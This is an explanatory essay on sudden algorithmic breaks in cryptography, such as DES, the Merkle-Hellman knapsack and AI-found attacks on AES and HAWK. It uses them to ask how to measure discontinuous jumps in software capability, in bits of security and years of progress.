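# Sudden breaks in cryptography and whether software capability can jump

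## Codes, attacks and the cost of computing

Cryptography is the study of methods that keep messages secret and show who wrote them. Almost all of these methods depend on a computing task that would take an eavesdropper too long to finish, often longer than the age of the universe. A few times since the early 1980s, mathematicians have found a new algorithm that finishes such a task within hours on an ordinary computer. The computers had not improved, so the gain came from the algorithm. These episodes bear on whether one idea can make an infeasible task easy almost at once.

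People who forecast AI care whether software capability can jump because some of their plans only make sense if AI abilities can leap far ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looks for single advances worth many years of earlier progress in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs. Cryptography is not among them, which is a pity because cryptographers publish estimates of how much work an attack takes, leaving a record of the work needed before and after each new idea.

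### Keys, trapdoors and signatures

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a string of zeros and ones. In a symmetric scheme, the sender and the receiver hold the same key. The most widely used symmetric scheme today is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001. Its designers published every detail of the method, and only the key is secret.

An attacker who intercepts a scrambled message can therefore always try one key after another until the text becomes readable, a method called exhaustive search. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit in the key doubles the time. Exhaustive search sets an upper limit on the computation an attack needs, and cryptanalysts look for attacks that need less.

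Two strangers who want to use a symmetric scheme first need a way to share a key. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps the other secret to decrypt them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the first such system available to the public, in 1977.

A toy version of RSA can use the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets 4 back as the remainder. The 7 is secret. To find it, the owner used the two primes to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then chose 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, gives one more than 20. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors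 can find the 7 the same way and read the message. Factoring 33 is trivial, but real keys use primes of about three hundred digits each, and no published method for ordinary computers can factor their product in a realistic time.

The secret exponent is an example of a trapdoor, which every public-key scheme needs. A trapdoor is a secret that lets a key's owner reverse a computation that is hard for everyone else to reverse.

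The same trapdoor can be used to make a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the owner of a key. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the secret power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anybody can check the signature by cubing 16, dividing by 33 and seeing that the remainder is 4. When the primes are large, nobody without the secret power could easily produce the signature.

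Documents are much longer than the numbers that a signature scheme handles, so the signer first puts the document through a hash function and signs the result. A hash function is a public procedure, with no key, that condenses a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different digest. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. The hash function is safe for signatures as long as nobody can find two such files, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

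A visit to a secure website uses all of these tools. The browser checks the site's signature, the browser and server agree on a fresh key using public-key methods, and a symmetric cipher encrypts everything after that.

### Nobody has proved that the hard problems are hard

Nobody has proved that any practical public-key scheme is hard to break. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) says these schemes rest on an unproven assumption that certain operations are intrinsically easier to do than to undo. RSA is considered safe on ordinary computers because many capable people have tried to factor large numbers quickly and failed.

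Cryptographers do publish what they call security proofs, but these are conditional. A typical one shows that anybody who could break the scheme could also solve some older mathematical problem that has resisted everyone so far. An unconditional proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. (There is one famous symmetric scheme with a complete proof, the one-time pad, but its key has to be as long as all the messages it will ever protect, which makes it useless for most purposes.)

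Public-key schemes are in more doubt than symmetric ones. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. In the world he called Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, so symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures all work. In Cryptomania, two strangers can also agree on a secret over a public line, which is impossible in Minicrypt. AI Frontiers reports that most specialists believe we live in one of these two worlds, but nobody knows which. Symmetric schemes are safer because there are many ways to scramble data thoroughly. Public-key schemes need a trapdoor, which depends on mathematical structure that an attacker may also be able to exploit, and researchers have found only a handful of suitable structures.

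Cryptography can be secure only because nobody knows a practical way to break it, as a recent case shows. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and reported no immediate threat to the public. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The discovery therefore changed only the best known attack, meaning the known method of breaking the schemes that takes the least computation, and left their true strength unchanged. The computation required by the best known attack is always an upper limit on the true difficulty of breaking a scheme.

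### How the work grows

The number of steps an attack takes depends on the size of the problem, which mathematicians write as *n*. This may be the number of bits in a key or the number of dimensions in a geometric puzzle. How fast the number of steps grows with *n* matters most.

In polynomial time, the work grows like a fixed power of *n*. If the power is 3, doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. In exponential time, adding a fixed amount to *n* doubles the work, as with exhaustive search. Quasi-polynomial and subexponential time lie between these two. Quasi-polynomial time grows like a power of *n*, but the power itself slowly increases as *n* grows. Subexponential time grows like an exponential whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The best published methods of factoring on ordinary computers take subexponential time. The table gives a typical formula for each kind of growth.

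| Growth | Steps | *n* = 64 | *n* = 512 | *n* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^18 | 2^27 | 2^36 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 2^36 | 2^81 | 2^144 |
| Subexponential | 2^(n^(2/3)) | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^64 | 2^512 | 2^4096 |

At a billion steps a second, 2^36 steps take about a minute, 2^64 take nearly 600 years and 2^81 take 77 million years. (Cryptographers usually quote just the exponent, as "bits of security".) If somebody finds a polynomial method for a problem of size 512 that previously had only an exponential one, the number of steps falls from 2^512 to 2^27, which take about an eighth of a second. No improvement in hardware comes close to that, so a new idea can matter much more in this field than a new machine.

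In the table, the subexponential formula gives the fewest steps of the four at *n* = 64, and it gives fewer than the quasi-polynomial one until *n* is nearly 1,000. The ranking by kind of growth may not hold at such sizes because it describes asymptotic cost, the behaviour for very large inputs with constant factors left out. Whether an attack is practical depends on its concrete cost, meaning the operations, memory and money needed at the sizes people actually use.

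An attack can be a big asymptotic improvement and still be impractical. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with the help of AI, that solves certain problems behind the newest US encryption standards in quasi-polynomial time. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of those standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

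### Lattices

The problems in that last example concern lattices, which recur in the history of broken codes as both a tool for attackers and a foundation for new schemes. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, it can be defined by two arrows, such as (26, 27) and (15, 16). The lattice consists of every point reachable from the origin by taking whole-number steps forwards or backwards along these arrows.

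Both arrows are long, and they point in almost the same direction, so they give a poor picture of the grid. Subtracting one arrow from another never leaves the lattice, though, and repeated subtraction gives better arrows:

- (26, 27) − (15, 16) = (11, 11)
- (15, 16) − (11, 11) = (4, 5)
- (11, 11) − 2 × (4, 5) = (3, 1)
- (4, 5) − 2 × (3, 1) = (−2, 3)

The arrows (3, 1) and (−2, 3) generate the same grid, and (3, 1) is as short as any arrow in it. Its length is about 3.2, compared with 37.5 for (26, 27). Lattice reduction means replacing a poor description of a lattice with one that uses short arrows, or short vectors.

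The procedure always succeeds quickly in two dimensions, but finding the shortest vector becomes very hard in several hundred. The best-known reduction algorithm, LLL (named after its inventors Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász), runs in polynomial time, but it guarantees only a fairly short vector, and the guarantee weakens as the dimension rises. Every published method that is certain to find the shortest vector in an arbitrary lattice takes exponential time. This difficulty makes a trapdoor possible. In some schemes, the owner keeps the short vectors secret and publishes the long ones.

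Many practical schemes use lattices with algebraic symmetry because it makes the computations more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore this symmetry and treat these lattices like any others. Anthropic's quantum algorithm, by contrast, exploits the symmetry.

### Full breaks and theoretical breaks

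Newspapers and researchers use "broken" to describe very different situations. A full break recovers keys or forges results at the sizes proposed for real use, with a feasible amount of computation. In 2022, an attack fully broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting messages against future quantum computers, by recovering its keys in about an hour on a single ordinary computer. A theoretical break takes less computation than the designers claimed an attack would need, but still far too much to carry out.

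AES provides an example of the theoretical kind. With a 128-bit key, the cipher repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier record. To use it, an attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choosing. Nobody will ever do this, and the attack does not affect the full ten rounds.

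An attack can be practical against a small version of a scheme but only theoretical against larger ones. Mythos also found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme built on lattices. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had set as a challenge, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and the attack does recover keys. It remains far too slow against the larger versions meant for actual use, so by the definition above HAWK suffered only a theoretical break.

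The distinction also affects how much trust a claim deserves. Anybody can check a full break by running the code to see whether it recovers the key. A theoretical break is an argument about how much computation the attack needs, and somebody has to work through it. Mythos found its AES attack in about a week, and Anthropic then needed two researchers and nearly a month to become confident it was right.

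### Competitions that invite attacks

If security means that capable people have tried to break a scheme and failed, they should try before anyone depends on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions for this purpose. AES came out of one, and since the 2010s NIST has run others for post-quantum cryptography, which consists of schemes that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

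A competition starts with a call for proposals. Teams submit complete specifications, with recommended key sizes and the strength they claim for each, and NIST publishes everything. Outsiders then look for attacks. After each round NIST drops some candidates and lets the remaining teams repair theirs. The contest that included HAWK began with a 2022 call for additional signature schemes. Its second round took 18 months and left nine candidates, whose teams could submit revised specifications before about two more years of review, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). During the second round, NIST sent a public mailing list a message, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025), again encouraging readers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security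 proofs.

The pace is slow because a flaw found after adoption remains in computers worldwide for a long time. Bringing a new algorithm into general use takes 10 to 20 years, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers.

Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a scheme must come from its surviving rigorous scrutiny, not merely from the absence of attacks. How much confidence survival justifies depends on how many people examined the scheme and how thoroughly. The main archive for cryptographic research received around 2,300 papers in 2025, from which AI Frontiers infers a community of a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review before Mythos found its attack, which took about 60 hours of work and cost roughly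 $100,000. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28. The next day, the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the competition (The Hacker News, 2026).

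## Bits of security as a measure of a break

The attack on HAWK-256 cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction of 26 bits. Whether that is a lot depends on what counts as work and on how fast attacks had been improving before.

### Work divided by the chance of success

Some attacks succeed only some of the time, so counting steps is not enough. If an attack takes *T* steps on average and succeeds with probability *p*, its cost in bits is

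log₂(*T* / *p*).

A scheme has n bits of security if the fastest attack on it takes 2^n steps. A step is usually roughly one encryption with the cipher under attack.

Because of the division by *p*, an attacker cannot get a lower figure just by giving up early. Against a 128-bit key, testing a single guess takes one step and succeeds with probability 2^−128, which makes 128 bits. Testing a quarter of the keys takes 2^126 steps and succeeds one time in four, which makes 128 bits again. (Somebody who carries on until the key turns up will need only half the keys on average, which makes 127. Nobody worries about the difference.)

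The formula needs adjusting when the attacker, instead of recovering a key, only has to choose between two answers, such as which of two messages an encrypted text contains, because a random guess is right half the time. Cryptographers then use the attacker's edge over random guessing, and some definitions square that edge.

### DES and its 56 bits

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the predecessor of AES. IBM designed it, the US National Security Agency modified it, and the government adopted it in 1977. Its key has only 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected at the time that a determined attacker could break it with a parallel computer costing about $20 million (Smart and Thomé, 2021, *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*). In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) designed a $1 million machine in detail and calculated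 that it would find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine to search for DES keys. It had about 1,500 custom chips, an ordinary PC to control them and a budget of about $210,000. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine tested 88.8 billion keys a second and solved a public challenge in 56 hours. By then it had covered 24.8% of the possible keys, or almost exactly 2^54. This was a lucky result, since the machine was designed to take 4.5 days on average.

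Luck also distorts the comparison with the previous record. A network of volunteers' computers had needed 39 days for a similar challenge that January, so the time fell by a factor of 17. But the volunteers had to search 88.4% of the keys, at an average of 19 billion a second, according to figures from Richard Clayton of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. The new machine was only 4.7 times as fast, and the rest of the improvement came from chance differences in how much of the search was needed to find each key.

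By 1998 a much cleverer attack on DES already existed. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had introduced linear cryptanalysis in 1993 and improved it the following year. It exploits a slight statistical tilt in the cipher:

1. The attacker collects many plaintexts (unscrambled blocks of text) together with their encrypted versions, all made with the same key.
2. Matsui found equations that link the parity of certain plaintext and ciphertext bits, meaning whether their sum is odd or even, to the parity of certain key bits. A perfect cipher would satisfy such an equation half the time. The best equations for DES hold, or fail, about 50.00006% of the time.
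3. Checking an equation requires a guess at 12 key bits that affect the first and last rounds. A wrong guess washes out the tilt, so the attacker tries all 4,096 guesses and ranks them by how far the count strays from half.
4. Two such equations yield 26 key bits between them. Exhaustive search finds the other 30.

With a tilt that small, the attacker needs about 2^43 pairs, or nearly nine trillion, to tell it from chance. Matsui carried out the attack in 50 days with twelve computers, and producing the pairs took 40 of those days. Junod later ran the attack 21 times and reported in *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* that the final search took at most 2^41 DES encryptions in about 85% of cases.

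Exhaustive search of 56-bit keys was a greater threat in practice than the 43-bit attack, although the 13-bit difference suggests that the latter saves a factor of 8,192. Exhaustive search needs only one or two blocks of known text, and the attacker's own machine does the rest. EFF's machine could recover keys for Word and Excel files when the operators knew only which program had created them.

Matsui's attack needs about 70 terabytes of known text, all encrypted with one key. On a ten-megabit network line, the victim would have to send data without pause for 21 months to produce that much. A careful victim changes keys long before that. For separate reasons, Arjen Lenstra's *Key Lengths* recommends a new key after about ten gigabytes for ciphers with 64-bit blocks, such as DES. Wiener called this linear attack and a related one "of only theoretical interest" unless somebody greatly reduced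 the data they needed. Both needed 2^47 texts at the time, and the later reduction to 2^43 did not make much practical difference.

Lenstra avoids the problem by defining security level to count only attacks that work from a single known pair. This excludes Matsui's attack, so he gives DES 56 bits. Others count the data as work, which can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Junod found that an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of success could stop the final search after fewer than 2^34 encryptions. Counting only that search, the attack takes about 37 bits of work at a 10% chance of success and about 41 at 85%, so stopping early looks better. But both versions need 2^43 pairs. If each pair counts as one step, the 10% version takes 46 bits and the 85% version under 44, so the longer search looks better.

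### Progress counted in years

Researchers who study sudden technological progress measure jumps in years instead of bits. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to bring the same improvement, minus the years that actually passed. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

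AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, the discontinuity is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once.

How far ahead of the trend a jump appears depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of warships, it was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola fits the warship data better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

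### Turning bits into years

Saving one bit halves the work of an attack. Better hardware also halves the cost of an attack each time computing per dollar doubles. If that doubling takes *D* years, a saving of *b* bits is equivalent to *b* × *D* years of hardware progress.

Lenstra uses this conversion to choose key lengths. He assumes that the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months and that DES gave adequate commercial protection in 1982. A cipher with λ bits of security then gives the same protection until the year 1982 + 1.5 × (λ − 56), which is 2018 for 80 bits.

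The 18-month figure is open to dispute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Su and colleagues, cited in an earlier Epoch AI survey, found that the speed of graphics chips, regardless of price, doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017.

The history of DES gives a similar spread. Lenstra measures the cost of an attack in dollardays, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it runs. A 1980 estimate put DES at 100 million dollardays, and Wiener's 1993 design came to about 150,000, which implies a doubling time of 1.4 years. But Wiener never built his machine. The machine EFF built five years later contained $130,000 of parts and took 4.5 days on average, which comes to 585,000 dollardays. From the 1980 estimate to that machine, the doubling time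 is 2.4 years.

The table converts four savings into years at different doubling times.

| Bits saved | *D* = 1.4 | *D* = 1.5 | *D* = 1.7 | *D* = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| 13 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 31.2 |
| 26 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 62.4 |
| 64 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 108.8 | 153.6 |

Changing the doubling time from 18 months to Epoch AI's 1.7 years moves a six-bit saving past the ten-year threshold and a 64-bit saving past the hundred-year threshold. The thresholds are round numbers, so this matters only when counting how many breaks fall into each class. For a single break, the uncertainty is a factor of less than two. Attackers' budgets also grow. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, an earlier presentation of Lenstra's model, assumes that they double every ten years. Combined with the 18-month doubling time, this gives attackers another bit every 1.3 years,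 so 26 bits correspond to 34 years instead of 39.

DES still had 56 bits of security after EFF switched on its machine in 1998, but the price of 2^56 steps had fallen. Cryptographers had predicted this, and Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) called the cost forecasts of the previous two decades "dead-on". Lenstra points out two ways in which a sudden algorithmic break is different. Hardware progress is steady partly because the industry plans around Moore's law, and nothing similar keeps cryptanalysis to a steady pace. Cheaper computing also weakens every scheme equally, while a new attack usually weakens only one kind.

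### When the earlier rate is zero

AI Impacts uses a slightly different method from the hardware conversion. It divides an improvement by the earlier rate of progress on the measure itself. If the measure is the work required by the best known attack, that rate is how fast earlier attacks had improved, and often they had not improved at all. For more than a decade after 1977, the best published attack on full DES was exhaustive search, so the measure stayed at 56 bits. The rate of progress over that period was zero, which makes the result of the division undefined.

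AI Impacts leaves out any point with fewer than two earlier ones, which excludes new schemes but not schemes with a long flat record. For a flat record, one could instead assume that progress totaled less than one bit over the whole quiet period. A 26-bit saving would then count as at least 50 years of progress after two quiet years, and at least 500 after twenty. The attack is equally good in both cases, so the figure mostly reflects how long the old attack had gone without improvement, perhaps because nobody was trying to improve it.

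It works better to measure the dollar cost of an attack, which falls even when cryptanalysts get nowhere. Suppose earlier attacks improved by *r* bits a year, the last improvement came *t* years ago, and a new attack saves *b* bits. Hardware has contributed *t*/*D* bits in the meantime, so the total gain is *b* + *t*/*D*. The earlier pace was *r* + 1/*D* bits a year. Dividing the gain by the pace and subtracting *t* gives

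(*b* − *rt*) / (*r* + 1/*D*) years.

When *r* is zero, this reduces to *b* × *D*, the hardware conversion. So the hardware conversion is AI Impacts' method applied to dollar cost when no earlier attack had improved. The next table compares the two measures for a 26-bit saving two years after the last data point, with an 18-month doubling time.

| Earlier improvement in attacks | Years, measured by work | Years, measured by dollar cost |
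|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a year | 24 | 14 |
| 0.1 bits a year | 258 | 34 |
| None | Undefined | 39 |

The dollar measure is much more stable, but only because steady hardware progress now makes up most of the trend. It does not measure how surprised the scheme's specialists were. A figure of 39 years means only that the idea cut the cost of breaking the scheme by as much as 39 years of cheaper computers would have.

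### What a logarithmic scale shows

Most jumps would be invisible on an ordinary scale, so counting in bits makes them easier to see, even though logarithms shrink big differences. Suppose one attack reduces the work of breaking a scheme from 2^128 steps to 2^100, and a second reduces it from 2^100 to 2^40. The first removes 99.9999996% of the work. The second would not show at all on a graph of the number of steps, although it is the one that lets somebody read the messages.

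The two drops are 28 and 60 bits. Steady hardware progress makes a straight line on the same graph, so a new idea stands out as a sudden drop. Cutting the work of an attack by a given factor produces the same size of drop wherever it starts.

That last property is also a drawback, because the practical effect of a break depends on how secure the scheme was to begin with. Describing a break therefore requires both the bits saved and the bits left. At a billion steps a second, the 26 bits saved on HAWK-256 cut the time for an attack from nearly 600 years to less than five minutes. The same saving on a 128-bit cipher would leave 2^102 steps, which nobody can carry out. Smart and Thomé report an estimate that breaking AES-128 on rented Amazon computers would have cost about 10^25 dollars in 2018, compared with $4,500 for DES. An attack would have to save 63 bits to bring that down to a million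 dollars. The 2026 attack on seven-round AES saved eight to ten bits, equivalent to 11 to 14 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling, but didn't affect anybody's security.

Even so, few technologies have such a good unit. AI Impacts lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton gins, including cotton ginned per worker per day, cost and injuries, and a jump in one need not appear in the others. Somebody looking for a jump can keep trying measures until one of them shows it. In cryptography, the obvious measure is the work needed to break a fixed public specification. Exhaustive search provides a starting value before anyone has found an attack, and designers state in advance how much strength they claim.

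A bit of security is not an exact unit, because a step may be one DES encryption in one paper and a much longer lattice computation in another. Lenstra corrects for this by adding the base-2 logarithm of how many times longer the step takes, so a step that takes ten times as long adds 3.3 bits. A correction of that size could account for all of a three-bit saving, but it hardly matters to a saving of 26 bits.

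### Costs that one number leaves out

Memory is the most common omission. After DES began to look weak, many users switched to triple DES, which encrypts each block three times with up to three different keys. Three keys have 168 bits, but an attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext can work from both ends. The attacker encrypts the plaintext with all 2^56 possible first keys and stores the results, then undoes the other two steps on the ciphertext with all 2^112 pairs of keys and looks for a match. This takes about 2^112 steps instead of 2^168, but the stored results fill about a million terabytes. Lenstra gives three-key triple DES 112 to 116 bits and regards the lower end as mostly theoretical because it ignores the cost of memory. Dollardays partly solve this problem, since a machine with more memory costs more.

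Storing results can also make the first key far more expensive to find than later ones. Smart and Thomé cite an estimate from around 2006 that a $12,000 device could do the preparation in a week, after which a $12 chip could find any DES key in half an hour. Measured in dollar-days (the price of the hardware times the days it runs), the preparation takes over 300,000 times as much as each later key. That is a difference of 18 bits, so a single figure for DES has to leave out either the preparation or the cost of each later key.

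Quantum computers use a different kind of step, and until somebody builds a large one, nobody can say how many ordinary steps a quantum step is worth. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 would find an AES-128 key in about 2^64 quantum steps. Subtracting 64 from 128 is therefore meaningless, although people sometimes conclude that AES-128 has 64 bits of security against quantum computers. Each quantum step is an entire AES encryption on quantum hardware, which is likely to be much slower and more expensive than an ordinary one. Grover's algorithm also gains less from extra machines, since a million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one, while a million ordinary computers doing an ordinary search finish a million times sooner. Smart and Thomé consider AES-128 out of reach even for a quantum computer.

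The hardest problem is that a published figure is only an upper limit on security, because it covers only the known attacks. Around 2004 Lenstra rated the hash function SHA-1 at 80 bits. He thought it reasonable to treat such figures as accurate for the foreseeable future, since a new weakness would most likely require a new insight, and those were rare. In 2005 a team under the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack that took less work than the 80-bit figure implied.

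## The knapsack cryptosystem and its break in 1982

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published their knapsack cryptosystem, one of the first public-key schemes, in 1978. The best published attack on a key of the usual size took about 2^50 steps. In the spring of 1982, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, found a new way to read messages encrypted with it almost as fast as the key's owner can.

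People took the scheme seriously because it was fast. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* puts it at more than 100 times the speed of RSA with a 500-bit key. But its public key was about 20,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for RSA, and its encrypted messages were twice as long as the originals.

### An easy problem in disguise

The scheme relies on the subset-sum problem, also known as the knapsack problem, which is to find some whole numbers, or weights, in a given list that add up to a target. For example, the task might be to find which of 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22 add up to 131. Five weights have only 32 subsets to check, but a hundred have 2^100.

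A faster method than trying every subset is to split the weights into two halves, compute every sum that each half can make, and look for two sums, one from each half, that add up to the target. For 100 weights, this takes about 2^50 steps. No polynomial-time method is known. The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for every case would prove that P equals NP.

Some lists are easy, though. In a superincreasing list, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. A sum of 40 must include the 30, because the other four numbers add up to only 26. That leaves 10. The 14 is too big, the 7 is needed because 2 and 3 add up to only 5, and the 3 completes the sum.

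Merkle and Hellman's idea was to start with an easy list and disguise it. In a toy version, the owner creates a key as follows:

1. Choose a superincreasing list, here 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, which adds up to 56.
2. Choose a modulus larger than that sum, here 61, and a multiplier that shares no factor with it, here 17.
3. Multiply each number by 17, divide by 61 and keep the remainder. This gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which the owner publishes. (The real scheme also shuffles them.)
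4. Find the number that undoes the multiplication. It is 18, because 17 × 18 = 306, which is one more than 5 × 61.

To send the five bits 01101, a stranger adds the second, third and fifth public weights, 51 + 58 + 22, and sends the total, 131. The owner multiplies 131 by 18, divides by 61 and gets a remainder of 40. These two steps turn each public weight back into its secret one, so the owner only has to find which weights in the easy list add up to 40. They are the second, third and fifth, which gives 01101.

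A typical real key had 100 weights, with secret values from about 2^100 to 2^200. Smaller secret weights would have been dangerous. If the smallest were 1, for example, one of the public weights would equal the multiplier.

### Doubts before the break

An eavesdropper who sees 131 and the public weights faces what looks like an ordinary subset-sum problem. But the owner made these weights from an easy list, and a quick method might exist that works only on lists made that way. NP-completeness doesn't rule this out, since it concerns the hardest cases.

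In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, Shamir showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor is as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. But a 1979 theorem by Gilles Brassard implies that breaking the scheme cannot be as hard as an NP-complete problem unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

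There were also more specific warnings. The total always reveals one bit about the message. In the toy key only 51 and 55 are odd, so an odd total such as 131 must include exactly one of them. Nobody found a way to exploit this, but Odlyzko reports that experts thought it suspicious. Shamir and Zippel broke a simplified version of the scheme in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (1978), but their attack didn't seem to work on the full version.

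Merkle was confident, and in 1976 he sent out flyers offering $100 to anyone who could break the code. Shamir kept one.

### How Shamir found a trapdoor

Multiplying a public weight *a* by 18 and taking away some whole number *k* of 61s leaves the secret weight *b*:

18*a* − 61*k* = *b*.

Dividing everything by 61*a* gives

18/61 − *k*/*a* = *b*/(61*a*).

When *b* is small, the right-hand side is tiny, so *k*/*a* is almost equal to 18/61, or 0.2951, as the toy key shows.

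| Public weight *a* | *k* | *k*/*a* | Secret weight *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 0.2941 | 2 |
| 51 | 15 | 0.2941 | 3 |
| 58 | 17 | 0.2931 | 7 |
| 55 | 16 | 0.2909 | 14 |
| 22 | 6 | 0.2727 | 30 |

An eavesdropper knows only the first column, but also knows that some whole numbers *k* make several of these fractions nearly equal. For the first and third rows, this means that the products 10 × 58 = 580 and 17 × 34 = 578 must be close. In a real key the products are around 2^400, but for the weights with the five smallest secrets they differ by only about 2^100. Products are so unlikely to be this close by chance that usually only one set of *k*s fits.

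The remaining task, finding those *k*s, is a case of integer programming, the search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Integer programming is NP-complete in general, but the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra (brother of Arjen, who proposed the key-length model) had recently found a method that takes polynomial time whenever the number of unknowns is fixed. In *Integer Programming and Cryptography* (Lenstra, 1984), he explains it using the problem of deciding whether a triangle drawn on a square grid contains a grid point. A long, thin triangle is hard to check because it may miss every point while passing near too many to test. Lenstra stretches the plane until the triangle is equilateral, which turns the square grid into a slanted lattice, and then finds short vectors for that lattice. Now either the triangle is so large that it must contain a point, or at most three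 lines of lattice points cross it, and he can check these one by one. With more unknowns the lines become planes, and each plane leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

The work grows very quickly with the number of unknowns, but Shamir needed only four or five of them, however long the key was. An attacker doesn't know which public weights correspond to the smallest secret weights, but can try every set of five. There are about 75 million such sets for a hundred weights, and that number grows only polynomially with the length of the key.

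The *k*s give an approximate value for 18/61, which is enough because any fraction between 5/17 and 13/44 works as a trapdoor for the toy key. If the attacker picks 23/78, multiplying the public weights by 23 and taking remainders after division by 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17, 38. This sequence is superincreasing and adds up to 68, which is less than 78. The same steps turn the intercepted 131 into 49, which is 38 + 8 + 3, so the attacker recovers the message 01101 without learning the owner's 17, 18 or 61.

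Shamir's method fails on some keys. Lagarias later proved that, for one variant of the method, the fraction of keys it fails to break shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of weights. A public-key scheme is useless once an attacker can break most of its keys, so these exceptions don't make the knapsack scheme usable.

### Lattice reduction

Lenstra's method was too slow for much practical use, and Odlyzko writes that nobody ever implemented it. Continued fractions, an old way of approximating a number with simple fractions, did the same job much faster for keys of the standard shape, but failed when the owner chose larger secret weights. The LLL lattice reduction algorithm, which Lenstra's work had partly inspired, was more general.

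LLL keeps an ordered list of vectors that generate the lattice, and repeats two operations:

1. From each vector, subtract whole-number multiples of the earlier ones, so that it leans along them as little as possible.
2. Take two neighbouring vectors and look only at the parts of them at right angles to everything earlier in the list. If swapping the two would cut the squared length of the first part by more than a quarter, swap them and go back to the first step.

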